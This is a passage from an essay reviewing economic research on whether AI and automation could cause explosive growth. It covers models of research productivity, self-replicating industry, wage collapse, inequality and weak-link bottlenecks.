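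But in Galor's theory, parents have no reason to change their behaviour until technical progress speeds up. Galor attributes that acceleration to a growing population and the slow accumulation of techniques, which doesn't easily explain why Britain industrialized before the far more populous China. Mokyr's account explains this better. The two theories seem to conflict less than the dispute suggests, since Mokyr mainly explains where the new techniques came from, and Galor explains why some societies took so much longer to benefit from them.

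### Physical action and information

Economists usually divide inputs into capital and labour. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, propose a different division. All production requires physical action, which they call hardware, and instructions for that action, which they call software. People supply both, since they have muscles and brains. In symbols,

$$Y = F(L + K,\; H + \Psi),$$

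where $L$ is physical labour, $K$ is machines (including computers as physical objects), $H$ is human mental work and $\Psi$ is digital software. The inputs inside each sum can replace each other, as a digger replaces men with shovels. Hardware and software can't replace each other to any great extent, because a digger is useless without instructions and instructions dig no holes.

This account fits the last two changes of base. In the Industrial Revolution, machines replaced muscle. Mental work then became scarce, and wages and the rewards for education rose. Since about 1980, software has begun to replace some mental work too.

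Growiec and colleagues estimated all four inputs for the United States from 1968 to 2019. They used descriptions of nearly a thousand occupations to split working hours into physical and mental work, and investment records to split capital into machines and software. The estimates in the last column of the table account for changes in what people did within the same job.

| Input | Growth per year (%) | Share of GDP growth (%) | Share if tasks within jobs change (%) |
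|---|---|---|---|
| Physical labour | 0.8 | 6 | −4 |
| Machines | 2.8 | 24 | 12 |
| Human mental work | 2.8 | 42 | 42 |
| Digital software | 4.8 | 28 | 47 |

Overall, software grew by 3.5 per cent a year and hardware by 1.8 per cent. Much of this difference comes from an assumption, which weakens it as evidence that knowledge accumulates faster than machines. Growiec and colleagues treat all technical progress as an improvement in software and set it at 1.5 per cent a year. Without that 1.5 per cent, software would have grown by about 2 per cent a year, hardly faster than hardware. The same assumption accounts for over half of the growth in human mental work.

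The estimate that allows for changing tasks is more convincing on this point. It has software growing by 3.9 per cent a year and hardware by 0.7. Assumed progress was only 0.7 per cent, so most of the gap would remain without that assumption. But the estimate applies West German figures for changing tasks to American jobs. Growiec and colleagues also had to guess how much of each type of equipment counts as software from whether people used it in physical or mental jobs. The division between software and hardware is useful, but the numbers are too uncertain to show how much faster information grew than physical capital.

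### Harder ideas and fewer people

Nonrival ideas don't wear out, but people still have to find them. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared growth with research effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth had not. They concluded that research productivity, or growth per researcher, had fallen by a factor of 41, about 5 per cent a year. Keeping the density of computer chips doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

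Part of this decline arises because Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, and a 1 per cent gain is a bigger absolute advance in a more productive economy. But American productivity has grown perhaps fourfold since the 1930s, so this can explain only a small part of a 41-fold fall.

A simple equation shows the consequences:

$$g_A = c\,R\,A^{-\beta},$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of technology, $R$ is the number of researchers, $c$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Steady growth then requires the number of researchers to keep growing, and technology grows at $1/\beta$ times that rate. Bloom and colleagues estimate $\beta$ at about 3 for the whole American economy. If the number of researchers grows by 4.3 per cent a year, technology grows by about 1.4 per cent. If their number grows by 1 per cent, technology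 grows by only about 0.3 per cent.

The supply of researchers depends in the end on the number of people. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones asked what happens if population shrinks instead of levelling off, as it will if families keep having fewer than two children. If the number of researchers falls at a rate $\eta$, technology approaches a ceiling:

$$\frac{A_{\text{final}}}{A_{\text{now}}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta\,g_A}{\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

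If $\beta$ is 3, technology is now growing by 1 per cent a year, and the number of researchers falls by 0.5 per cent a year, technology would never quite double. Even if ideas didn't get harder to find, technology would rise only about sevenfold before progress stopped. Falling births allowed incomes to grow in Galor's theory, but in Jones's, births that stay too low eventually stop that growth because too few people are left to find new ideas.

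Societies can postpone this by moving more people into research, especially in countries where few people have had the chance to do it. If one person in a thousand does research, and the number of researchers grows 4 percentage points a year faster than population, everyone would be a researcher in about 175 years. The practical limit would come much sooner, since most people would still have other work to do.

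## Would digital minds accumulate faster than human ones?

It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a worker, and the next one has to start from the beginning. This limits the number of researchers and everyone else who uses knowledge. If software could do people's mental work, firms could add digital workers as fast as they could build computers to run them. Digital minds might then replace human ones as the base of the economy, much as machines replaced land.

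### Workers that firms could copy

Hanson made this case for general readers in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could do most jobs would affect the whole economy. Even a technology that made factory equipment almost free would affect less than a tenth of American output. Hanson gives three reasons why machine workers would speed up growth:

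1. Firms could make them much faster than families and schools can produce human workers. Hanson thinks this could easily double or quadruple growth rates.
2. Computing has long been getting cheaper faster than the economy has been growing. If most workers were computers, the cost of a worker would fall at the same pace.
3. A faster-growing economy would buy and develop more computers. With more people using and studying them, computers would improve faster than before.

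Cheaper computing has not visibly raised growth so far, but Hanson's argument applies only once a computer can do a worker's job rather than just help with it.

Training would also be cheaper, because a firm would pay for it only once. If training a digital mind costs $F$ and the hardware for each copy costs $c$, then $N$ copies cost

$$\text{cost per worker} = c + \frac{F}{N}.$$

Suppose training costs $1 billion and the hardware for each copy costs $30,000. With a hundred copies, each costs about $10 million in total, but with a million copies, each costs $31,000. Hanson adds that a firm could train several machines intensively and copy only the best.

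Copying a program takes moments, but every copy needs a computer to run on. The number of digital minds at work can therefore grow only as fast as the stock of hardware, unless better programs let each computer run more of them. Whether digital minds would accumulate faster than human ones depends on how fast an economy can build computers.

### Brain emulations and present AI

Hanson had in mind brain emulation, not the kind of AI that companies sell today. Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to record every part of every neuron, then build a computer model in which each part responds to signals as the original does. If the scan and the models were good enough, the program would behave like the person whose brain they had scanned. Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy a few thousand or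 less. He thought emulation was the most likely way to reach human-level machine intelligence within a century.

Companies have trained AI systems on vast amounts of text and other data instead of scanning brains. Hanson's points about copying and hardware apply to these systems too, but his expectation of a sudden change is harder to apply to them. He pictures jobs as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. An emulation would be about as good as a person at nearly everything, so a small further rise would flood a wide plateau of jobs at once.

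Present AI systems have much more uneven abilities. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) notes that AI had begun to produce original proofs of long-open mathematical problems, and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Yet an AI running a small shop reminded Binder of a child with a lemonade stand. Machines with such uneven abilities may take over jobs a few at a time, and the tasks that are hard to automate could matter for longer than Hanson's picture suggests.

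The growth argument does not require either kind of machine to be conscious. A firm that replaces an accountant with software needs correct accounts, whether or not the software feels anything. Hanson thinks emulations might well be conscious and have wills, but he sets the question aside when he discusses growth. Consciousness could still affect growth indirectly, since a country that recognized such minds as persons might restrict how firms copy them. Hanson doubts that such laws would hold without harsh enforcement everywhere, because the profits from cheap machine workers would create a large black market.

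### The growth rate of an automated economy

In an ordinary economy, investment in machines can't sustain growth by itself, but it can if machines do all the work that people do. In the simplest version of the model that Trammell and Korinek use, output is

$$Y = AK + BL,$$

where $K$ is capital, including the machines that replace workers, and $L$ is the number of people. $A$ is the output from one unit of capital, and $B$ is the output of one person. Since machines make machines, $A$ is also the number of new machines that one machine could build in a year.

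If people save a share $s$ of output and a fraction $d$ of capital wears out each year, capital grows by $sY - dK$. Once machines produce nearly everything, $Y$ is close to $AK$, and the growth rate is

$$g = sA - d.$$

Growth is therefore the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. The table shows two illustrative cases.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Saving rate, $s$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
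| Output per unit of capital, $A$ | 0.32 | 0.7 |
| Depreciation, $d$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Growth per year | 3% | 30% |
| Doubling time | 23 years | 2.3 years |

Both economies are fully automated, but the first grows no faster than many countries do today. With full automation, growth need not stop for lack of workers, and its speed depends on how much people save and how productive the machines are. If people in the first economy saved less than about 16 per cent of output, machines would wear out faster than savings could replace them, and the economy would settle at a size that depended on its human workforce.

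The more machine workers cost, the lower $A$, the output per unit of capital, will be. Suppose that 300 units of capital and a workforce earning 60 units a year together produce 100 units a year. If machines that can replace the whole workforce cost six weeks' wages, they add about 7 units of capital, and $A$ is 0.33. If they cost ten years' wages, they add 600 units, and $A$ is 0.11. With depreciation at 5 per cent a year, people would then have to save 45 per cent of output just to keep the capital stock from shrinking. Firms might still adopt such machines, because if the interest rate is also 5 per cent, owning one costs a year's wages per year, the same as employing the worker it replaces.

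Labour's share of income falls towards zero in both columns. If people and machines each produce half of output at the start, people's share drops to 5 per cent after about 7 years in the fast case and about 60 in the slow one. Wages stay the same throughout, since each person still adds $B$ to output.

### How fast could factories copy themselves?

The most detailed estimates come from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of essays by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Binder uses a method worked out by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which industry could grow if it reinvested everything it made and needed no human workers. The data come from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and from other official figures on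 the equipment and buildings each industry uses and how quickly they wear out.

With a single good, the calculation is simple. Let $m$ be the share of output that industry uses up as materials, and $b$ the capital it needs for each unit of yearly output. The maximum growth rate is then

$$g_{\max} = \frac{1-m}{b} - d.$$

Suppose half of output goes on materials, each unit of yearly output needs 0.7 units of capital, and a tenth of capital wears out each year. If the rest of output is reinvested, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 61% a year, doubling about every 14 months. Binder does the same calculation for hundreds of goods at once and also finds the mix of industries that grows fastest, which has far more construction and machine-building than the present economy.

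The table gives the doubling times, in years, that follow from Binder's growth rates. Each row adds an assumption to those of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Plants used as now | Plants staffed day and night | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
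| Building and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects machine workers to be cheap enough that they make little difference to the doubling time. A 30,000-dollar robot that replaces labour worth 30 dollars an hour around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing were both ten times as expensive, doubling would take 2.1 years instead of 1.2, with plants used as much as they are now.

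Construction delays matter more, though not enough to prevent fast growth. If buildings came into use two years after the materials went into them, and equipment after six months, the economy would still double in about a year and a half with plants staffed day and night. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives each industry its own delay, and the result hardly changes.

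Energy could slow growth considerably. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. If the energy came from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, or from nuclear power, Binder's estimate for plants staffed day and night would rise from under 11 months to roughly a year and a half. Metals matter less, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output and manufacturers could often replace copper with aluminium.

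The assumption that owners reinvest most of what they produce has the largest effect on growth. Binder notes that people now consume about four fifths of output, and that most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. In a rough model with a single good, where a tenth of capital wears out each year, an economy that could grow at 56 per cent a year by reinvesting everything would grow at only about 3 per cent if it reinvested a fifth. Binder expects much higher saving, because returns would be high and rivals would be investing too. If two equal countries could both grow at 80 per cent a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

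Binder's figures measure physical output, not GDP. Machines would make goods so cheap that today's prices would be a poor way to add them up. The fastest-growing economy would also make mostly machines, metals and buildings, so doubling its output would not double the number of haircuts or school lessons.

The present economy also lacks the right mix of industries. It makes many consumer goods and few machine tools, so Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

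These estimates show what machines could do if they needed no human help, but not whether such machines will exist. Similarly, a person who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does little to establish how likely it is. Averages for whole industries may also hide one essential product whose output firms can't expand quickly, such as the equipment for making advanced chips. On the other hand, Binder assumes 2017 production methods. An automated economy might need less capital than the tables suggest, because factories without people would need no canteens and vehicles without drivers would need no cabs.

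### Bacteria and computer chips

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, independent researcher Carl Shulman points out how quickly some organisms multiply. Cyanobacteria can use sunlight to double their numbers in as little as 12 hours, and duckweed can double in a couple of days. Fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks, and each has a moving body and a small brain to control it.

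This is good evidence that the laws of physics allow complex things to copy themselves quickly, so the lower limit on doubling time could be very short. But it is weak evidence about factories. A bacterium makes its parts inside one cell from materials in the water around it, while a factory depends on mines, power stations and thousands of suppliers. Evolution has also had billions of years to improve the bacterium. Binder's tables are better evidence of what industry could do with methods it already has.

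Shulman's other benchmark is how long a chip would take to earn back its price. An advanced AI chip cost about 30,000 dollars when he spoke, and he thinks it performs roughly as many calculations as a human brain. If it could do work worth 100 dollars an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks running continuously. Shulman accepts that chips would cost more if makers tried to expand quickly. In 2022 the chipmaker TSMC had revenue of about 70 billion dollars and plant and equipment worth about 100 billion. To pay for a second set of factories within a year, it would have to charge far more, but buyers could afford the higher price if each chip did the work of a skilled professional.

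Growth this fast would not last long on Earth. Shulman estimates that people could capture 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight reaching the planet before waste heat or lack of space became a serious problem. Five per cent is about a thousand times present energy use, so reaching it would take ten doublings. If energy use doubled every year, the economy would reach that limit in a decade. By then there would be about a million watts for each person now alive, enough to run 50,000 machine minds as efficient as the human brain.

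### Adding machine researchers

Binder's calculation and the formula $g = sA - d$ both hold technology constant. Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production from automating research because the two have different effects.

If machines do all the work of production and technology keeps improving, $A$ rises, and the growth rate rises with it. Their example is a population of robots that doubles in the first year and triples in the second. A natural resource in fixed supply changes this. Suppose it always earns 5 per cent of income, roughly its share today, and machines earn the rest. Growth then settles at

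$$g = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha},$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of technology and $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to capital. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, raising capital's share from a third to 95 per cent raises growth from 1.5 to 20 per cent. Without any technical progress, this economy would eventually stop growing, because each new robot would have less land and fewer minerals to work with. Binder's yearly doublings would then be a long burst and not a permanent rate.

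Automating research alone would speed up technological growth only modestly. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy implies that when technology improves by 1 per cent, keeping up the pace of progress takes about 3 per cent more research effort. If people still do the production work, that improvement makes the economy only about 1 per cent richer, so it can afford only about 1 per cent more machine researchers. With population growing by 1 per cent a year, automated research would raise the long-run growth of technology from about 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

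There could still be a large temporary jump in research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips is growing fast. The jump could also shorten the wait for machines that can do everything else.

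The result changes if progress is easier to sustain than Bloom and colleagues found. As more people have gone into research, their average ability seems to have fallen, and firms could avoid this decline by copying their best machine researcher. In one estimate that allows for the decline, each 1 per cent gain takes about 1.7 per cent more effort, which is still too much to change the result. For computer chips, though, the figure is only about 0.2 per cent. If better chips were all that machine researchers needed, progress could feed on itself very quickly.

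Research may also need things that adding researchers can't provide. Some experiments have to be done one after another, and others need information that comes only from using products in the real economy. A million virtual engineers could design a new engine overnight, but they might still have to wait a year to learn how it wears.

Growth is fastest when both production and research are automated. If natural resources earn 5 per cent of income and machines earn the rest, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 20 per cent more capital. That is far more than the 3 per cent extra effort that research requires, so growth keeps accelerating. Kremer described the same loop between people and ideas, but here machines take the place of people.

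Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes this acceleration as a robust prediction of one of the best-supported theories of growth. It also says the theory may leave out other bottlenecks that limit growth today. The case for fast growth from self-copying machines is simpler because it doesn't depend on a theory of how people or machines find ideas.

### When would wages fall?

Wages may not fall even if machines do the same work as people. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. When immigrants have different skills from existing workers, trade between the two groups raises the existing workers' total wages, though some of them lose. Similarly, if robots are even slightly worse than people at some jobs, abundant robots could make human work in those jobs more valuable.

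The table gives some of their long-run results for the case where technology keeps improving and the improvements go mainly into machines. In every row, labour's share of income falls to zero.

| How machines replace workers | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfectly | Keeps accelerating | Rise ever faster |
| Perfectly | Keeps accelerating | Stay flat |
| Imperfectly, with a fixed natural resource | Faster but steady | Could rise or fall |
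| Perfectly, with a fixed natural resource | Faster but steady | Fall towards zero |

Wages can rise without limit while labour's share of income disappears, because capital income can rise faster. Wages can also fall if better robots draw investment away from the tools that people use. In one version of the model, tools earn a third of income in the part of the economy where people work. If robots improve by 10 per cent a year, human workers' productivity has to grow by more than 5 per cent a year for wages to rise.

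Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look at the period before machines can do everything. They divide work into many small tasks that all contribute to output. Machines can do a fraction $\Phi$ of these, and only people can do the rest. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}.$$

The left side is capital per worker, measured in units that each do as much work as one person. If there are four such units per worker, labour stays scarce until machines can do 80 per cent of tasks. After that, the tasks only people can do no longer employ everyone, so some people have to compete with machines, and a worker earns no more than a machine. Wages therefore collapse while a fifth of tasks still need people. More capital postpones the collapse but can make it steeper. In one example with ten units per worker, wages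 start to fall when machines can do 83 per cent of tasks, and they drop by about 85 per cent.

Wages thus depend on a race between automation and investment. Under Korinek and Suh's assumptions, people eventually save 56 per cent of output, capital yields half its value each year and 10 per cent of it wears out, so the growth formula gives 18 per cent a year. If some tasks always remain for people, the long-run growth of wages follows from how fast those tasks disappear:

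| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 14% | 8% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation is good for wages up to a rate of 9 per cent, because people do fewer tasks with more capital to support them. Above that rate, machines take over tasks faster than investment can make the remaining human work more valuable.

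In simulations where machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. They rise a little first if full automation takes twenty years, but collapse after about three years if it takes five. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse there too, but recover after about nine years, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

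Fixed natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. In Korinek and Suh's model, if a fixed resource earns 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even if some tasks always need people. Automating research helps wages, because better technology raises what everyone produces, including people who compete with machines.

The size of these collapses is uncertain. Trammell and Korinek show that two versions of such a model can fit today's data equally well but imply very different wages after full automation. The order of events is more reliable. Wages can rise in the early stages of automation and still fall later, so workers whose pay rises as AI spreads can't conclude that it will keep rising.

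### Who would own the machines?

If wages became a small part of income, a person's living standard would depend mostly on what they owned or received from others. Hanson expects the wealth of property and business owners to grow about as fast as the economy. He thinks a small part of that wealth could keep everyone comfortable, but many people would start with nothing.

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If capital earned all the income and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. That would exceed the highest national figure for income on record, 0.63 for South Africa in 2014.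 Income could become even more unequal than wealth is now, because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would do little to help automated production, and 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

Inequality could then keep growing, because some people save more than others and wealthy investors often earn higher returns. Suppose two families start with the same fortune, and one reinvests 90 per cent of its returns while the other reinvests 50 per cent. With continuously compounded returns of 5 per cent a year, the first is about 1.5 times as rich as the second after twenty years. With returns of 30 per cent, it is 11 times as rich. In the present economy, investment by the rich eventually lowers returns and raises wages, but this correction disappears if machines don't need workers. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is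 attracting investment with cheap labour.

Trammell and Patel therefore argue for a high and progressive tax on capital. They accept that it would slow growth and that owners would try to avoid it. An investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries could put all new money into the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5 per cent, the investor would have twice as much capital there as in the other country after around a decade. At 100 per cent, this would take a year. Countries would have to coordinate, but each would have a strong reason not to. A tax on land and minerals would avoid this problem, but they earn only about 5 per cent of income.

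In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman is less worried about poverty. If output rose a hundredfold and governments kept redistributing the same share of it, even people without jobs or savings would be much richer. This depends on governments continuing to redistribute, and Binder warns that a state with automated factories and weapons would no longer need its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their people today.

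The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that this would happen only if machines replaced people perfectly or capital kept growing faster than labour forever. Capital stops accumulating if its return no longer covers depreciation plus the 3 to 5 per cent a year that savers want for waiting to spend their money. Capital's share might rise from 30 to 70 per cent and stay there, which would still leave workers a substantial part of income.

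Albrecht also argues that rapid progress in AI makes this outcome more likely, because it makes last year's machines obsolete and so raises depreciation. This is a good objection to treating $d$ as constant, but in the slow case of the growth formula, capital yields 32 per cent a year and depreciates by 5, so depreciation would have to rise to about 28 per cent to stop accumulation. Computer chips may lose value that fast, but buildings and power lines don't. An obsolete chip can also do as much work as before. It loses value because newer chips do more, and that improvement raises $A$.

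His objection to the tax is stronger. As long as production still requires both people and machines, a tax that discourages investment leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages. Trammell and Patel design their tax for an economy in which wages hardly matter, so a government that introduced it before then could hurt the people it meant to protect.

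## What could keep the economy dependent on human labour?

Production could keep needing both people and machines for a long time. The reason economists have worked out in most detail is that a few essential tasks may stay hard to automate.

### Slow workers and fast machines

A weak link is a task that is hard to replace and improves slowly, so it limits total output. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces much of the idea to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory. The theory is named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, whose failure in 1986 would have destroyed the shuttle even if every other part had been perfect.

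Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much weak links had mattered in the past. The March 2026 version of their paper covers American private business as a whole since 1950, and five sectors separately. Each sector's output depends on many tasks, each of which can be done by either workers or machines. Firms automate a task when a machine can do it more cheaply.

At that moment the worker and the machine cost the same, so the switch itself gains the firm nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. In symbols,

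$$g_{\text{TFP}} = b + s_K\,(m - h),$$

where $g_{\text{TFP}}$ is growth in total factor productivity, $s_K$ is capital's share of income, $m$ and $h$ are the rates at which machines and people get better at their tasks, and $b$ is $h$ plus progress from all other sources. For private business, $b$ is at most −0.1 per cent a year, $s_K$ is 0.35, and the gap between machines and people is at least 3.6 percentage points. That adds up to the actual growth rate of 1.2 per cent. With such a gap, a machine that only just matches a worker today will be about twice as good as that worker in twenty years.

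People hardly improve once better schooling is accounted for, as it already is in the official figures. A graduate today, to use Jones and Tonetti's example, would probably not be much better at inverting a matrix without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

| Sector | Period | Remaining human tasks automated each year (%) | Machines' lead in productivity growth (points, at least) | Productivity growth lost without further automation (%, at least) |
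|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87 |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28 |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57 |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50 |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50 |

The last column is an estimate of what would have happened if machines had improved as they did but firms had never given them new tasks. Machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent by 2023. If their share had stayed at a third, even very rapid progress on those tasks would soon have made little difference, because people would still have been doing the other two thirds at nearly the old pace.

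Those percentages are the least reliable part of the work. Machines have surely improved faster than people, but nobody knows by how much. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list at least 100 tasks for each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In their January version, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more and warned that the ChatGPT estimates were the key "weak link" in their results.

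### If thinking cost nothing

Suppose machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share $s$ of all spending, and nothing else changed. Output would then rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2 per cent if $\sigma$ is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, at a third of output. Making all of it free would raise output by 19 per cent if $\sigma$ is 0.3, by 50 per cent if it is 0.5, and more than threefold if it is 0.75.

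They use 0.3, which is lower than most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, because those estimates also reflect firms giving machines new tasks.

Conversable Economist takes these small gains as a reason to expect modest effects on growth for a decade or two, and adds that organizations and governments can also be weak links. But the calculation makes the strong assumption that nothing else changed, so the accountants and programmers whose work had become free would sit idle. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a similar model in which people and equipment move to the tasks that remain. The exponent becomes $1/(1-\sigma)$, and with $\sigma$ still at 0.3 the gain from free cognitive work rises from 19 to 78 per cent. That is probably too generous, since few accountants could quickly become electricians, but many people would change jobs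 over a decade or two.

If machines could cheaply do all but a tenth of tasks and $\sigma$ were 0.5, output in this model would rise a hundredfold. Erdil and Besiroglu think that $\sigma$ would have to be below about a third to prevent enormous gains, and they consider that implausibly low. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is just below that threshold. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the value of $\sigma$, which nobody has measured directly.

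Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, consider how AI might affect the American economy by 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth, while in the extreme one it does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15 per cent a year. One year at that rate would raise output by most of the total gain that Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for automating *all* cognitive work, so the two calculations must rest on very different assumptions about the rest of the economy.

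### The last few tasks

In Jones and Tonetti's forecast, machines help with research as well as production. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger economy pays for more research. They run the simulation twice, once with machines improving as they have in private business and once with all machines improving as they have in the computer industry.

| | As in private business | As in computers |
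|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

These numbers are still changing. In slides from May 2026, Jones showed growth reaching 13 per cent in the faster case. Bayesian Investor, a critic, writes in the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that growth reaches that rate in 2040 and that the newer version of the paper uses an elasticity of 0.2. The faster case also starts at about twice the average US growth rate of the past 150 years, so it is better read as a thought experiment than a forecast.

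What happens in the very long run depends on the last few tasks. In the slower simulation:

- If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. Almost all income then goes to workers, because machines have made everything else nearly free.
- If machines can eventually do every task, almost all income goes to the owners of capital and growth explodes.
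- If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share of income stays a little above a third, while growth slowly climbs towards 19 per cent a year.

Aghion and colleagues had already modelled an economy like the last of these, in which the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but people still earn about two thirds of income.

The three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so people could learn very little from decades of growth figures about whether the economy will always need their labour.

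The slow acceleration comes mainly from the low elasticity. Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the feedback in one number, roughly

$$\Phi \approx \frac{h + x/(1-\sigma)}{g},$$

where $x$ is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year and $g$ is the growth rate of total output. Growth explodes if $\Phi$ is above 1. With $h$ at 0.5 per cent, $x$ at 1.7, $g$ at 3 and $\sigma$ at 0.3, it comes to just under 1. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.5 would make it 1.3. The slower forecast is therefore very close to the line between fast growth and an explosion, though even an explosion could take a long time to build up. In the faster simulation $\Phi$ is about 2, and the explosion still takes around forty years.

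Bayesian Investor accepts the model but expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that people will probably keep for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building, and helping a confused elderly patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth depends on, because learning systems now transfer skills between tasks and robots mainly need more data, computing power and ordinary engineering. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of this progress.

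The timing of capable robots seems to explain most of the disagreement. But Bayesian Investor goes too far in claiming that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. If energy were the new weak link, the elasticity would still determine how much the energy supply limited output, though it would no longer protect anyone's job.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find much faster growth. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation of tasks advances fast enough, but the two sides disagree about how fast it will advance.

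Past experience gives some support to the slow view. Jones points out that self-driving cars have been on their way for more than twenty years, since a 2005 contest held by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it one of the better objections to explosive growth that tasks may vary widely in difficulty, so that automating them all could take decades. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years would mean growth of only about 12 per cent a year. But they think the transition could plausibly take 30 or 40 years at most, with most of the growth near the end, when automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations with full automation, most of the growth also comes near the end, but the transition takes longer.

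### Land, energy and building time

An economy that needed no workers would still need land and energy. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the ground. Towns, roads and factories cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand about 67-fold. Without gains in efficiency, growth of 30 per cent a year would use up that land in 16 years.

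So these limits would not prevent a burst of very fast growth. But the land figure is too high, because much of the other 98.5 million square kilometres is farmland and forest. If buildings could cover only half of the habitable land, the burst would last about 13 years. Large errors in such figures barely change when the burst would end. Shulman's estimate for energy was about twenty times as high as this one, a difference of only four or five doublings.

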